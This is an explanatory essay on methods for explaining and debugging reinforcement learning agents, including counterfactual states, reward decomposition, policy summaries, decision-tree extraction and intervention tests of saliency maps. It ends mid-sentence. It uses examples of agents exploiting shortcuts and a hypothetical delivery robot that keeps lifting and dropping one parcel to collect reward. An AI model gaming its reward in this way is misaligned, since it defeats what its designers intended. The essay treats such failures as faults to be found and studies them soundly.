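A simplified robot observes only two numbers, the brightness of the corridor (b) and how far the door is open (d), each between 0 and 1. It drives whenever 0.9b + 0.1d is above 0.5. With the lights on and the door open, both numbers are 1 and the sum is 1. The smallest change that brings the sum down to 0.5 gives a counterfactual state with b at about 0.45 and d at about 0.94. In that state the robot stops because the corridor is dim, even though the door is almost fully open, which is the wrong reason to stop. If the two weights were swapped, the counterfactual state would be a bright corridor with the door less than half open.

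The search is harder with images because changes too small for a person to see can alter a network's choice, so the smallest change in the pixels may explain nothing. The method in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) instead searches the agent's internal representation of the image, then generates an image to match.

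1. **Split the agent.** The early layers of the network turn a game picture into 256 numbers. The last layer turns those numbers into a probability for each action.
2. **Train networks to draw.** An encoder compresses the picture to 16 numbers, and a generator redraws it from those numbers and the action probabilities. A third network tries to guess the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The 16 numbers end up describing whatever has no bearing on the agent's choice, so the generator has to rely on the action probabilities for the rest.
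3. **Compress the internal description.** Another pair of networks maps the 256 numbers to a point w in a space where small movements tend to produce realistic results.
4. **Search.** Starting from the point w₀ for the real picture, the program adjusts w to make the following sum as small as possible, where π(a′) is the probability of the alternative action a′:

   ‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′))

5. **Draw the result.** The generator combines the new action probabilities with the original 16 numbers.

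The first term of the sum penalizes large changes, and the second decreases as the probability of a′ rises. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the second term from −0.11 to −2.30, so the search will accept a squared distance of up to about 2.2 to achieve it.

In one example from the game Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots. The counterfactual state, in which the agent would move right instead, is the same scene with one enemy missing. This suggests that the agent was responding to that enemy.

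To test the method, Olson and colleagues needed an agent with a flaw that people could not notice by watching it play. Several attempts failed. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding. Removing the protective barriers from view made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. The researchers could not train a competent agent that was blind to the enemies. Finally, they hid the agent's own ship. This agent needed 160 million training steps, compared with 50 million for the normal one, but it reached almost the same average score, and people could not identify it as the flawed one by watching it play.

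Counterfactual states can expose this flaw because the position of a ship that the agent cannot see has no effect on its choices. Over a series of examples, the changes that lead the agent to choose a different action should involve the enemies but not the ship's position. A single example would prove little, since the smallest such change might happen not to involve the ship even if the agent could see it. The same reasoning applies to a robot with a dead sensor.

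The pictures are also reconstructions, and the procedure does not guarantee that the agent would take the alternative action if it were shown the finished picture. The agent receives four successive frames but the generator draws only one, so a counterfactual state cannot show that the agent would have reacted differently to a faster bullet. Olson and colleagues compared their method with a search through 25 million recorded game states for the most similar one in which the agent took the other action. That search always returns a real picture, but one that may differ from the original in many ways, so the reader has to guess which difference mattered.

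The method explains one choice at a time, and its developers say that it does not address a policy's long-term effects. When the robot has just delivered a parcel and is about to lift it again, the counterfactual state in which it would drive away instead might be the same desk with no parcel on it. A reader might find that odd, but the picture would not show that the robot keeps lifting the parcel all day or that the reward function rewards this.

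### Reward decomposition

The reward function is often a sum of separate terms, and reward decomposition makes use of this. An ordinary agent learns a single Q-value, or estimated return, for each action. A decomposed agent learns one estimate for each type of reward c, and these add up to the whole:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the rejected action's estimate from the chosen action's for each type of reward. Suppose the robot's designers have added a penalty for battery use and a small bonus for staying in marked lanes. The robot can go through a crowded corridor or take a detour.

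| Type of reward | Corridor | Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8.2 | 7.4 | +0.8 |
| Battery use | −0.4 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Collisions | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Lane keeping | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Total | 6.9 | 6.6 | +0.3 |

A list of differences by reward type gets hard to read with more than a few types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The robot takes the corridor, whose disadvantages add up to 1.2. Delivery alone gives an advantage of only 0.8, so the set also includes battery use, which brings the total to 1.5. The explanation then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show that both advantages were necessary. Without battery use, the advantages come to 0.8, and the collision term alone exceeds that, so the explanation leaves out lane keeping.

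The robot predicts about one collision in the corridor but still goes that way to save some time and battery. This choice follows from the reward function, which subtracts 1 point for a collision and adds 10 for a delivery. Someone who has never thought about how to weigh collisions against deliveries can see from the table that this weighting is wrong. Reward decomposition can therefore expose a misspecified reward when its terms are badly balanced.

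Juozapaitis and colleagues studied agents in Lunar Lander, a task in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Agents also earn shaping rewards, which are extra points for partial progress such as approaching the pad or slowing down. The agents landed consistently, but the shaping rewards governed almost all their decisions, even near the ground, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most.

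*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) reports the same pattern with a different training method. It measures a component's influence by how much the agent's preferred adjustment to its action changes when that component is left out. A large component can have no influence: if the robot predicted 8.2 points for delivery whichever way it went, that prediction would not affect its route.

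The estimates have to describe what the whole agent will do. In the training method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, every component learns from the same next action, the one with the highest total:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here r_c is the reward of type c just received, s′ is the next state, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total there. An older method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), computes each component's values as if that component alone would choose all later actions. In a small grid world with gold and a treasure chest, where reaching the treasure ends the episode, an HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. The decomposed values showed why. The treasure component's values were about equal for every move, since the treasure would still be in reach. The gold component's values were higher for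 moves that kept the episode going, since the agent could go for the gold next. The agent kept waiting because the summed value of waiting included both rewards.

These values faithfully explained the agent's choice, because the agent acts on their sum, but they were misleading as a forecast of what it would collect.

Decomposed values can also reveal faults in the learning process. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive estimates for terms that can only be negative, such as a penalty for speed. They traced these to the program that adjusts the network's weights, which produced small positive errors early in training that later updates amplified. A single total value would probably have hidden these errors. MacGlashan and colleagues also saw estimates of the crash penalty drift above zero in their agents. Forcing the estimates to stay negative made them easier to read but did not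 improve the landings.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared each component's prediction with the return the agent then received. In Lunar Lander the two generally agreed, except that the prediction for the landing bonus went flat at the end of an episode. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent couldn't tell how soon the bonus would arrive. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving made the predictions much better.

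The comparison with actual returns matters because value estimates are, in the paper's words, "an agent's beliefs, not ground truth". If the robot had never learned that the corridor is dangerous, the table would list −0.1 for collisions there, and the corridor would look like an excellent choice. Finding the mistake would require a record of what actually happens in the corridor.

Decomposition covers only the objectives that have a term in the reward function. If the designers forgot to penalise blocking a fire exit, there will be no row for it. The estimates also do not predict the effect of a new reward function. Changing the weight on collisions from 1 to 20 gives new totals for the present policy, but an agent retrained with that weight might behave differently.

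For the robot that keeps lifting and dropping one parcel, the estimated delivery reward would be about 411 points, compared with about 25 for doing the job as intended. The type of reward is correct, so the reader would have to notice the error from its size. A breakdown by time would help more. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, estimate what outcome an agent can expect at each future step after an action. For this robot, their method would show a delivery every two steps, which is clearly too often for real trips to the mailroom. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 10 studies that explain actions by expected reward and 16 that use the states the agent expects to reach.

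### Policy summaries

The methods so far explain single decisions, and someone has to choose which decisions to examine. A policy summary is a small selection of episodes or moments chosen to convey how an agent behaves. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose moments by how much the agent's next action matters, according to the agent's own Q-values. The importance of a state s is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

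with the maximum and minimum taken over all the actions available there. In their tests with a version of Pac-Man, the program ran the agent through 50 games and kept five clips. Each clip had 40 states, ending 10 steps after the important one. When the program met a state more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaced that clip, and it left a gap of at least 50 states between clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for a newer kind of summary.

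Suppose the robot visits four kinds of place and the summary has room for two clips. Its Q-values are as follows.

| State | Forward | Turn | Stop | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty hall | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Person in a doorway | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| Junction by the right office | 6.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Top of an unmarked staircase | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 0.4 |

The summary shows the robot turning correctly at the junction and waiting for the person, but it leaves out the staircase. Going forward there sends the robot down the stairs and ends the episode, so the true value of that action is 0. Stopping is no better, because this robot's policy would send it forward at the next step. Turning away is worth 7.5, so with correct values the staircase would have an importance of 7.5 and rank first. The summary omits it because the robot's estimated values do not reflect the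 danger, and the same error makes the robot drive over the edge.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people find important. Strong agents have the same problem wherever their estimates are wrong. Selecting states by value also tends to produce clips of the agent succeeding. When the agent predicts a large difference between actions, it normally takes the one it rates best, and if its estimates are sound, the clip shows it acting well. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such clips as representative of an agent's best performance, and adds other criteria to help people understand an agent's limitations as well as its capabilities.

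The worst action can distort the importance score when an agent has many actions it would never choose, so *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the difference between the best and second-best Q-values. The staircase scores 0.3 on that measure, still below the junction and the doorway at 0.5 each. A second version of HIGHLIGHTS compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. This avoids five clips of the same junction, but once the summary is full, the staircase is added only if it scores higher than the state it most resembles.

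A better remedy is to judge importance by something other than the agent's own values. *I Don't Think So* builds summaries from states where two agents disagree, so comparing the robot with one that avoids stairs would put the staircase in the summary. If both robots drove over the edge, they would agree, and the summary would leave the staircase out. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets the user request clips by describing how they start, how they end and what happens in between. The system turns the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded behaviour, without using the agent's values. In the game Frogger, where a frog crosses a road and a river, a user who notices the frog hopping backwards for no apparent reason can ask for every clip where this happens. The robot's owner could ask for clips that begin near stairs, but would have to think of stairs first,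 and the library would need to contain such clips.

An error that appears in a clip is easy to recognise because the reader sees behaviour rather than numbers. One summary of a barely trained Pac-Man agent included a ghost catching it. A summary made in a new office could reveal goal misgeneralisation by showing the robot with the last-desk habit going past the addressee. In clips from the training building, both that robot and the one that relies on corridor lights would look faultless. A clip also doesn't identify the cause of the behaviour it shows.

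### Surrogate decision trees

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate the agent. A decision tree is a popular surrogate because a person can follow it: if the door is less than half open, stop; otherwise, if a person is within two metres, stop; otherwise, drive. Each condition and each final action is a node of the tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method that trains such a tree in a loop.

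1. **Record the agent.** The program runs the original agent and saves each state with the action it chose.
2. **Weight the states.** It samples from these records, choosing a state more often the more the worst action there would cost. The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value the agent gives the state if it acts as usual.
3. **Train a tree** on the sample.
4. **Run the tree.** The tree makes mistakes and reaches states that the agent would have avoided. The program asks the original agent what it would do in each of them and adds the answers to the records.
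5. **Repeat**, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

Step 4 is necessary because a copy trained only on the agent's own episodes has no examples of how to recover from a mistake. The weighting in step 2 keeps the tree small by concentrating on states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. For Atari Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that played perfectly, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not give the best possible performance for their size.

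For an agent that always takes its highest-rated action, V(s) equals max Q(s, a), so VIPER's weight is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to rank states. VIPER therefore also gives little weight to a dangerous state if the agent rates all the actions there about equally. For example, a robot might turn away from the staircase but rate turning at 7.9 and the other actions at 7.8, which gives that state a weight of 0.1. If all four kinds of place appear equally often, the staircase makes up about 2 percent of the training sample and the junction 73 percent. A tree small enough to read might learn to turn at the junction, stop for the person and go forward everywhere else, so it would drive the robot down the stairs that the original agent avoided.

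#### What a tree allows people to prove

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. They built a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom. Five numbers describe its state: the ball's position and speed in each direction, and the paddle's position. The physics and the tree both consist of linear rules that apply in different regions, so the researchers could write the whole system as a set of inequalities. They wanted to show that any ball that starts in the top half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the player never loses. They used a solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, to search for a starting position from which the ball does not return in time.

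The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The tree had only 31 nodes and had played 50 perfect games, but that many games cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 6 percent. The researchers found the region where the tree took a bad action and added one node to correct it. With either this fix or a slightly longer paddle, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

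VIPER introduced this fault when it copied the original network, so an engineer who used the tree to look for errors in the network would have reported one that wasn't there. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the network has other counterexamples. Their proof is useful to someone who deploys the corrected tree in place of the network, but it guarantees nothing about the network itself.

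Another of their experiments shows why it helps to state the desired property separately from the reward. They trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, and both the network and its tree earned the maximum score. The reward only required that the pole stay up, and neither controller was stable, since neither reliably brought the cart and pole back to rest at the centre. The researchers had to copy a different controller, designed for stability, to get a tree they could prove stable, and the proof covers only small disturbances and approximate physics. They also proved that a cart-pole tree keeps the pole up while the cart moves, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics.

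For Atari Pong, where no model of the game's physics was available, "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" checked a more limited property: how far the inputs can shift before the decision tree changes its action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A standard tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

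#### Errors lost in the copy

A copy can leave out a fault in the original as well as add a new one. The Pong network took the game's screen as input, but VIPER's tree received measurements such as the position and speed of the ball. If an engineer copies the light-following robot into a tree whose inputs are the robot's position and the state of the door, the tree cannot contain a rule about lights. In the training building, where the light always matches the state of the door, a rule about the door reproduces the robot's behavior perfectly. The engineer would find the tree sensible and approve the robot, which still follows lights and is unsafe.

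A tree can score as well as the agent it copies without acting like it. Bastani and colleagues construct a small example with two imperfect copies of the same agent. One differs from the agent at a single crucial step and earns nothing. The other differs at almost every step but earns nearly the full reward by a different route. The second copy is the better controller, but it explains the agent poorly because it rarely chooses the same actions. A tester should therefore check how often a tree chooses the agent's action, especially in unfamiliar states, as well as how well it scores.

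A small decision tree can't copy some agents well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when a tree approximates the original poorly, the tree's policy also performs poorly. A larger tree may do better, but nobody can read it. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

A faithful tree that is small enough to read can reveal errors. If the light-following robot's tree can use both the lights and the door, and it tests the lights first, it shows the shortcut. If a tree has no test for stairs, the robot either ignores them or has never needed to avoid them. The lift-and-drop robot's tree would contain a rule to lift any parcel lying on its own desk, which is a strong hint about the reward function to anyone who asks why the rule is there.

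### Inherited mistakes and required access

Reward decomposition, HIGHLIGHTS and, when Q-values are available, VIPER all depend on the agent's own value estimates. If the agent wrongly predicts that an action is safe, reward decomposition lists no danger, the HIGHLIGHTS summary leaves the moment out and VIPER's decision tree gets little training on it. The Go program KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, so an explanation built on that estimate would have presented a lost game as safe. Saliency maps and counterfactual states avoid this problem when they use the policy's output. However, Greydanus and colleagues also made saliency maps of what affects the value estimate, and those inherit its errors.

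The best protection is to compare the agent's estimates with something the agent did not estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues used the returns actually received. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents. An engineer can also search the recorded episodes for the largest gaps between predicted and actual return, and investigate those first. At the staircase, the predicted return is 7.8 and the actual return after a fall is 0, so a single recorded fall would put the staircase at the top of the list.

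The choice of method also depends on access to the agent. Black-box tools use only an agent's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also use its internals. Rachum and colleagues class saliency maps and tree extraction among the methods that need a model's internals, but the versions described here need less. Greydanus and colleagues' maps require only the raw action scores, and VIPER can use action probabilities when there are no Q-values. A supplier could provide these scores or probabilities without handing over the network. Amitai and colleagues' method needs only recordings of the agent at work.

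The table uses the five sources of error set out at the start: faults in code or sensors, insufficient skill, shortcuts, misspecified rewards and goal misgeneralisation. In every row, "can show" means that the method can reveal the error to a reader who knows what sound behaviour would look like.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Errors it can show | Errors it cannot show, or easily misses |
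|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of this picture affect the choice? | Ability to alter inputs; raw action scores | Shortcuts that use a small visible cue; lack of skill where the agent overlooks an object | Misspecified rewards; shortcuts that use memory or overall brightness |
| Counterfactual state | What would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise? | Network internals; millions of recorded states | Shortcuts; sensor faults that hide part of the scene | Misspecified rewards; errors that develop over many steps |
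| Reward decomposition | Which rewards does the agent predict from each action? | Separate reward terms; an agent trained on them | Badly balanced rewards; faults in training code; missing inputs | Objectives that no reward term covers; shortcuts; dangers the agent does not predict, unless compared with actual returns |
| Policy summary (HIGHLIGHTS) | What does the agent do where it predicts that most is at stake? | Q-values; a simulator or recordings | Lack of skill and goal misgeneralisation, if they occur in the clips | Dangers the agent does not predict; shortcuts that work in the recorded setting; the cause of any error |
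| Surrogate tree (VIPER) | What simpler rule acts like the agent? | The agent's choice in any state; Q-values or action probabilities; a simulator | Shortcuts and missing conditions, if the copy is faithful; breaches of a stated property by the tree itself | Faults lost in copying; faults in states with low weight; misspecified rewards, except through odd rules |

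## Testing whether an explanation is true

A saliency map that highlights the ceiling lamp suggests that the delivery robot bases its decisions on the corridor lights. This explanation is testable because it implies a prediction about what the robot will do when the lights and the doors give conflicting cues. To test an explanation, an engineer derives a prediction from it, makes a deliberate change to the environment or the agent, called an intervention, under which the prediction could fail, and compares the prediction with what happens.

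### From explanation to prediction

Four simple rules would explain why the robot drives down a corridor.

| Situation | Follows the lights | Follows the door | Requires both | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit, door open | Drives | Drives | Drives | Drives |
| Dark, door closed | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Lit, door closed | Drives | Stops | Stops | Drives |
| Dark, door open | Stops | Drives | Stops | Drives |

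The training building produces only the first two situations, where all four rules agree. The other two situations together identify the rule, though either one alone leaves two candidates.

The tester should write down the prediction before running the test, since an explanation is easy to fit to a result afterwards. A control also helps. This is an equally conspicuous change that should make no difference if the explanation is right. If repainting the walls stops the robot as often as switching off the lights does, the lights may have no special role.

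The way the tester makes the change matters too. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of intervention. A distortion, such as a blur, changes the picture without changing the situation it depicts. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the situation but keeps the concept under test, as when a wall of bricks is replaced by its mirror image. A "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter. For example, switching off the corridor lights is fat-handed if it also hides the door from the robot's camera. A robot that relies on seeing the door might stop only because the door is hidden, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it was responding to the lights themselves.

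### Claims drawn from saliency maps

Researchers who used saliency maps seldom ran such tests. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them contained 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. All 46 identified the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three had further experimental support, which for one of them was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some claims could not be tested as worded. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that the agent had not made this mistake. The survey covers papers up to 2019, so it does not show how common untested claims are today.

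The paper recommends stating such claims in a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

Its main example is Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at tunnels, which are gaps through the wall that let the ball destroy bricks from behind. In the fixed form, the claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that the agent therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

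In one frame, the saliency map was bright at the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels wherever they appeared, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the bricks sideways in a version of the game that lets an experimenter reposition any object. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's salience therefore depended heavily on its position, so the original map was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

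This experiment tests the saliency map more directly than the agent's behaviour, because the researchers measured saliency in the altered frames but not where the agent then sent the ball. An agent might, for example, aim at tunnels on the right and ignore those on the left. Counting the shots that enter a relocated tunnel would test the behaviour.

Their second experiment did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, possibly because the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed only the displayed number, either resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random values, freezing it, or counting down from 3,000. Over 50 runs of each change, the agent collected less reward than normal, typically because it died early. The map had therefore highlighted something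 that affected the agent's play. But the score's saliency varied over time in almost the same way under every change, and its variations correlated only weakly with the loss of reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the maps gave little indication of how much harm each change would do.

The third claim, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, came from watching the saliency maps. Simple measurement undermined it. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the statistically clearest correlation between distance and saliency for any of the five enemies was −0.275, and it shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved that enemy themselves. Measuring the first correlation required no intervention, so a tester who has only recordings can still reject some explanations.

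Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring, but not for explaining. In Amidar, for example, the map suggested a good experiment, but only the experiment showed that the score display affected how long the agent survived.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

An explanation of how a good player plays Pong seems easy to judge because the game is simple. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the final score ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained ordinary neural-network agents that averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human reference player. Saliency maps of such agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch.

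The researchers found the flaw using a different kind of agent, the Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent (SCoBot), which they had designed to be readable. It makes each decision in three stages.

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. In most of these experiments the list came from the game's memory, so it was almost perfect.
2. Functions written by people turn the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
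3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers. VIPER, the tree-copying method, then converts the network into a decision tree.

Each stage is a bottleneck because the next stage receives only its output. A person can read which relation led to an action and can delete an object from the list so that the agent cannot use it.

The Pong SCoBot scored 17.2. The researchers followed its decision tree for one moment of play and found that the agent chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then discovered that the game programs the opponent to follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 10,000 samples of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6 percent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

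To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and the ordinary agents dropped to the level of random play. The researchers then trained new SCoBots with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so hiding it does not make the game unplayable.

The tree could explain only the SCoBot. It gave the researchers a hypothesis about the ordinary agents, which they had trained separately, and they tested that hypothesis by hiding the opponent. The saliency maps of those agents highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did matter, but could not show that an agent was using the paddle to estimate the ball's position. A viewer who saw all three objects highlighted would naturally assume that the agent used each for its proper purpose.

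A drawback of SCoBots is that someone has to choose the objects and relations in advance. If these don't include the cue that another agent's shortcut relies on, a SCoBot's tree cannot reveal the shortcut, just as a copied tree with no input for the corridor lights cannot reveal a shortcut that relies on them.

### Easier games, lower scores

To find out how many other agents depend on cues like the one in Pong, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. HackAtari alters a game's memory during play. Most of the variations make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so a lower score does not simply mean a harder task. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stays still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent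 hits the ball back. The opponent is still visible, but its height no longer indicates the height of the approaching ball.

The researchers tested agents trained with six methods on 32 variations of 17 games, without retraining them. They also tested several agents that receive information about objects instead of the full picture. They recruited people to play 15 of the variations, and 128 participants remained after the researchers excluded those who stopped playing or had technical problems. The table shows typical scores on the original game and then on the variation, for three of the training methods and for people.

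| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent waits after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
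| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the crossing is trivial when every car is stopped. The DQN agent still scored nothing, while the IMPALA agent did slightly better than it had with moving cars. The training method therefore made a great difference in this game, although IMPALA agents also lost more than half their performance on 10 of the 15 variations that people played. Of all the agents, SCoBots lost the least on average, about 20 percent.

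To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues measure every score from the level of random play:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

Random play scores about −20.6 in both the original and changed versions of Pong. The PPO agent fell from 38.6 points above that score to 5.6 above it, a drop of 85 percent. People rose from 5.4 points above it to 8.4, a gain of 55 percent. Yet the agent's reduced score of −15 was about as good as people's score on the original game, so these percentages measure adaptation to the change and are a poor guide to who plays better.

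Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. People improved on 13 of the 15 variations. They did slightly worse when extra police cars chased them in Bank Heist, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Because everyone played the variation last, some of the improvement may come from practice. Practice probably doesn't explain a score that doubles when the cars stop, but it could explain a rise from 8 to 10 in Breakout, especially with only eight or nine people per game.

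Kangaroo needs separate treatment because the variation removes the monkeys that agents punch for points, and that alone could make their scores collapse. The result is good evidence that the agents never learned to rescue the joey, but it does not show that they relied on a misleading cue.

### Shortcut, unfamiliar input or impossible task

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but a drop in score alone does not establish this. An agent that has only seen balls of one colour may fail with a red one because it does not recognise it. Colour is also not a misleading cue in a game where it never changes.

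The human comparison is not conclusive, because people know a great deal before they start. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) reports that an agent did about equally well on versions of a game that hid what the objects were, or even that they were objects. These versions were designed to remove knowledge that human players use and the agent never had. A person who sees a red ball already knows that balls come in many colours, so a change that is trivial for people can be large for a network.

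The right repair depends on which explanation is true. Training in corridors with varied decoration would help a robot confused by unfamiliar wallpaper, but a robot that follows the lights needs practice in lit corridors with closed doors.

Control changes can narrow the possible explanations for a failure. When Blüml and colleagues coloured all the bricks in Breakout red, the PPO agent scored 413, slightly more than its usual 391. When they coloured the paddle and ball red, it scored 4. The failure therefore came from recolouring the two objects the agent most needed to find, not from colour changes in general.

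A tester also has to check that the change did not make the task impossible. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) does this by training other policies that cannot see the suspect feature. If one of them succeeds in the altered environment where the original agent fails, the task can still be done. If every policy fails, the change may have made the task too hard.

The researchers tested ReCCoVER on a taxi that collects passengers in a small grid and takes them to one of four destinations. The taxi also received a description of the passenger, which usually indicated the destination. The researchers planted a flaw by scrambling the destination during training, so that the agent learned to rely on the description. ReCCoVER checked 16 important states and flagged the four where the taxi was about to drop someone off. It flagged no pick-ups, where the destination does not yet matter. In a second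 task, the agent had learned to follow the car in front and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged one of two states, the one in which the car ahead runs a red light.

These answers are correct, but the tests were easy because Gajcin and Dusparic supplied only four sets of visible features for the taxi and three for the traffic task, and the right one was among them. An agent with 20 features has more than a million possible sets. ReCCoVER also uses the agent's own value estimates to pick important states, so it has the same blind spot as HIGHLIGHTS. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the work as exploratory.

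Even if a policy that cannot see the feature succeeds, the original agent may have failed because the feature looked strange, which could not confuse a policy that never sees it. For example, some SCoBots played Pong without the opponent on their list. Their success showed that the task was possible, but not why the original agents failed.

The lazy opponent is better evidence on that point, because it looks the same as usual and only its movement changes. This change does not defeat every agent trained on the original game. The scores of two PPO agents that saw only the game's objects, with the background removed, fell from 18 and 19 to 12, a much smaller drop than that of the agent that saw the full screen.

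The most informative test would be to use the explanation to predict the particular mistake the agent will make. A tester could place the opponent's paddle at a chosen wrong height while the ball approaches. An agent that relies on the paddle should then move to the matching wrong place, whereas one that is just confused should miss in no consistent direction. Similarly, the robot driving confidently into a closed door under bright lights is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the robot hesitating in a strange building.

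### Testing the explanation method

An intervention usually tests one explanation of one agent, but other checks can rule out a whole explanation method before anyone relies on it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes one such check, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store whatever the network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned ought to change when they are replaced.

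The researchers randomized the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output. Saliency maps from some methods, including plain gradients, changed as they should. Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers were random. They still showed crisp outlines of the object, as an edge detector would, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for evidence of what the classifier had learned.

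An engineer can run this check quickly and without a simulator on any agent whose weights are available. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on every weight in a Pong agent and still mislead the viewer about how the agent uses the opponent's paddle.

Mathematics sets a further limit on methods that divide a model's output among its inputs, giving each a share of the credit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) makes three main assumptions:

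- The method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the share that its contribution would get on its own.
- The models under study can be moderately complicated functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

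Two widely used methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, are complete and linear. Suppose someone uses the shares to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near a given input, such as responding to a small change. The theorem then says that, in the worst case,

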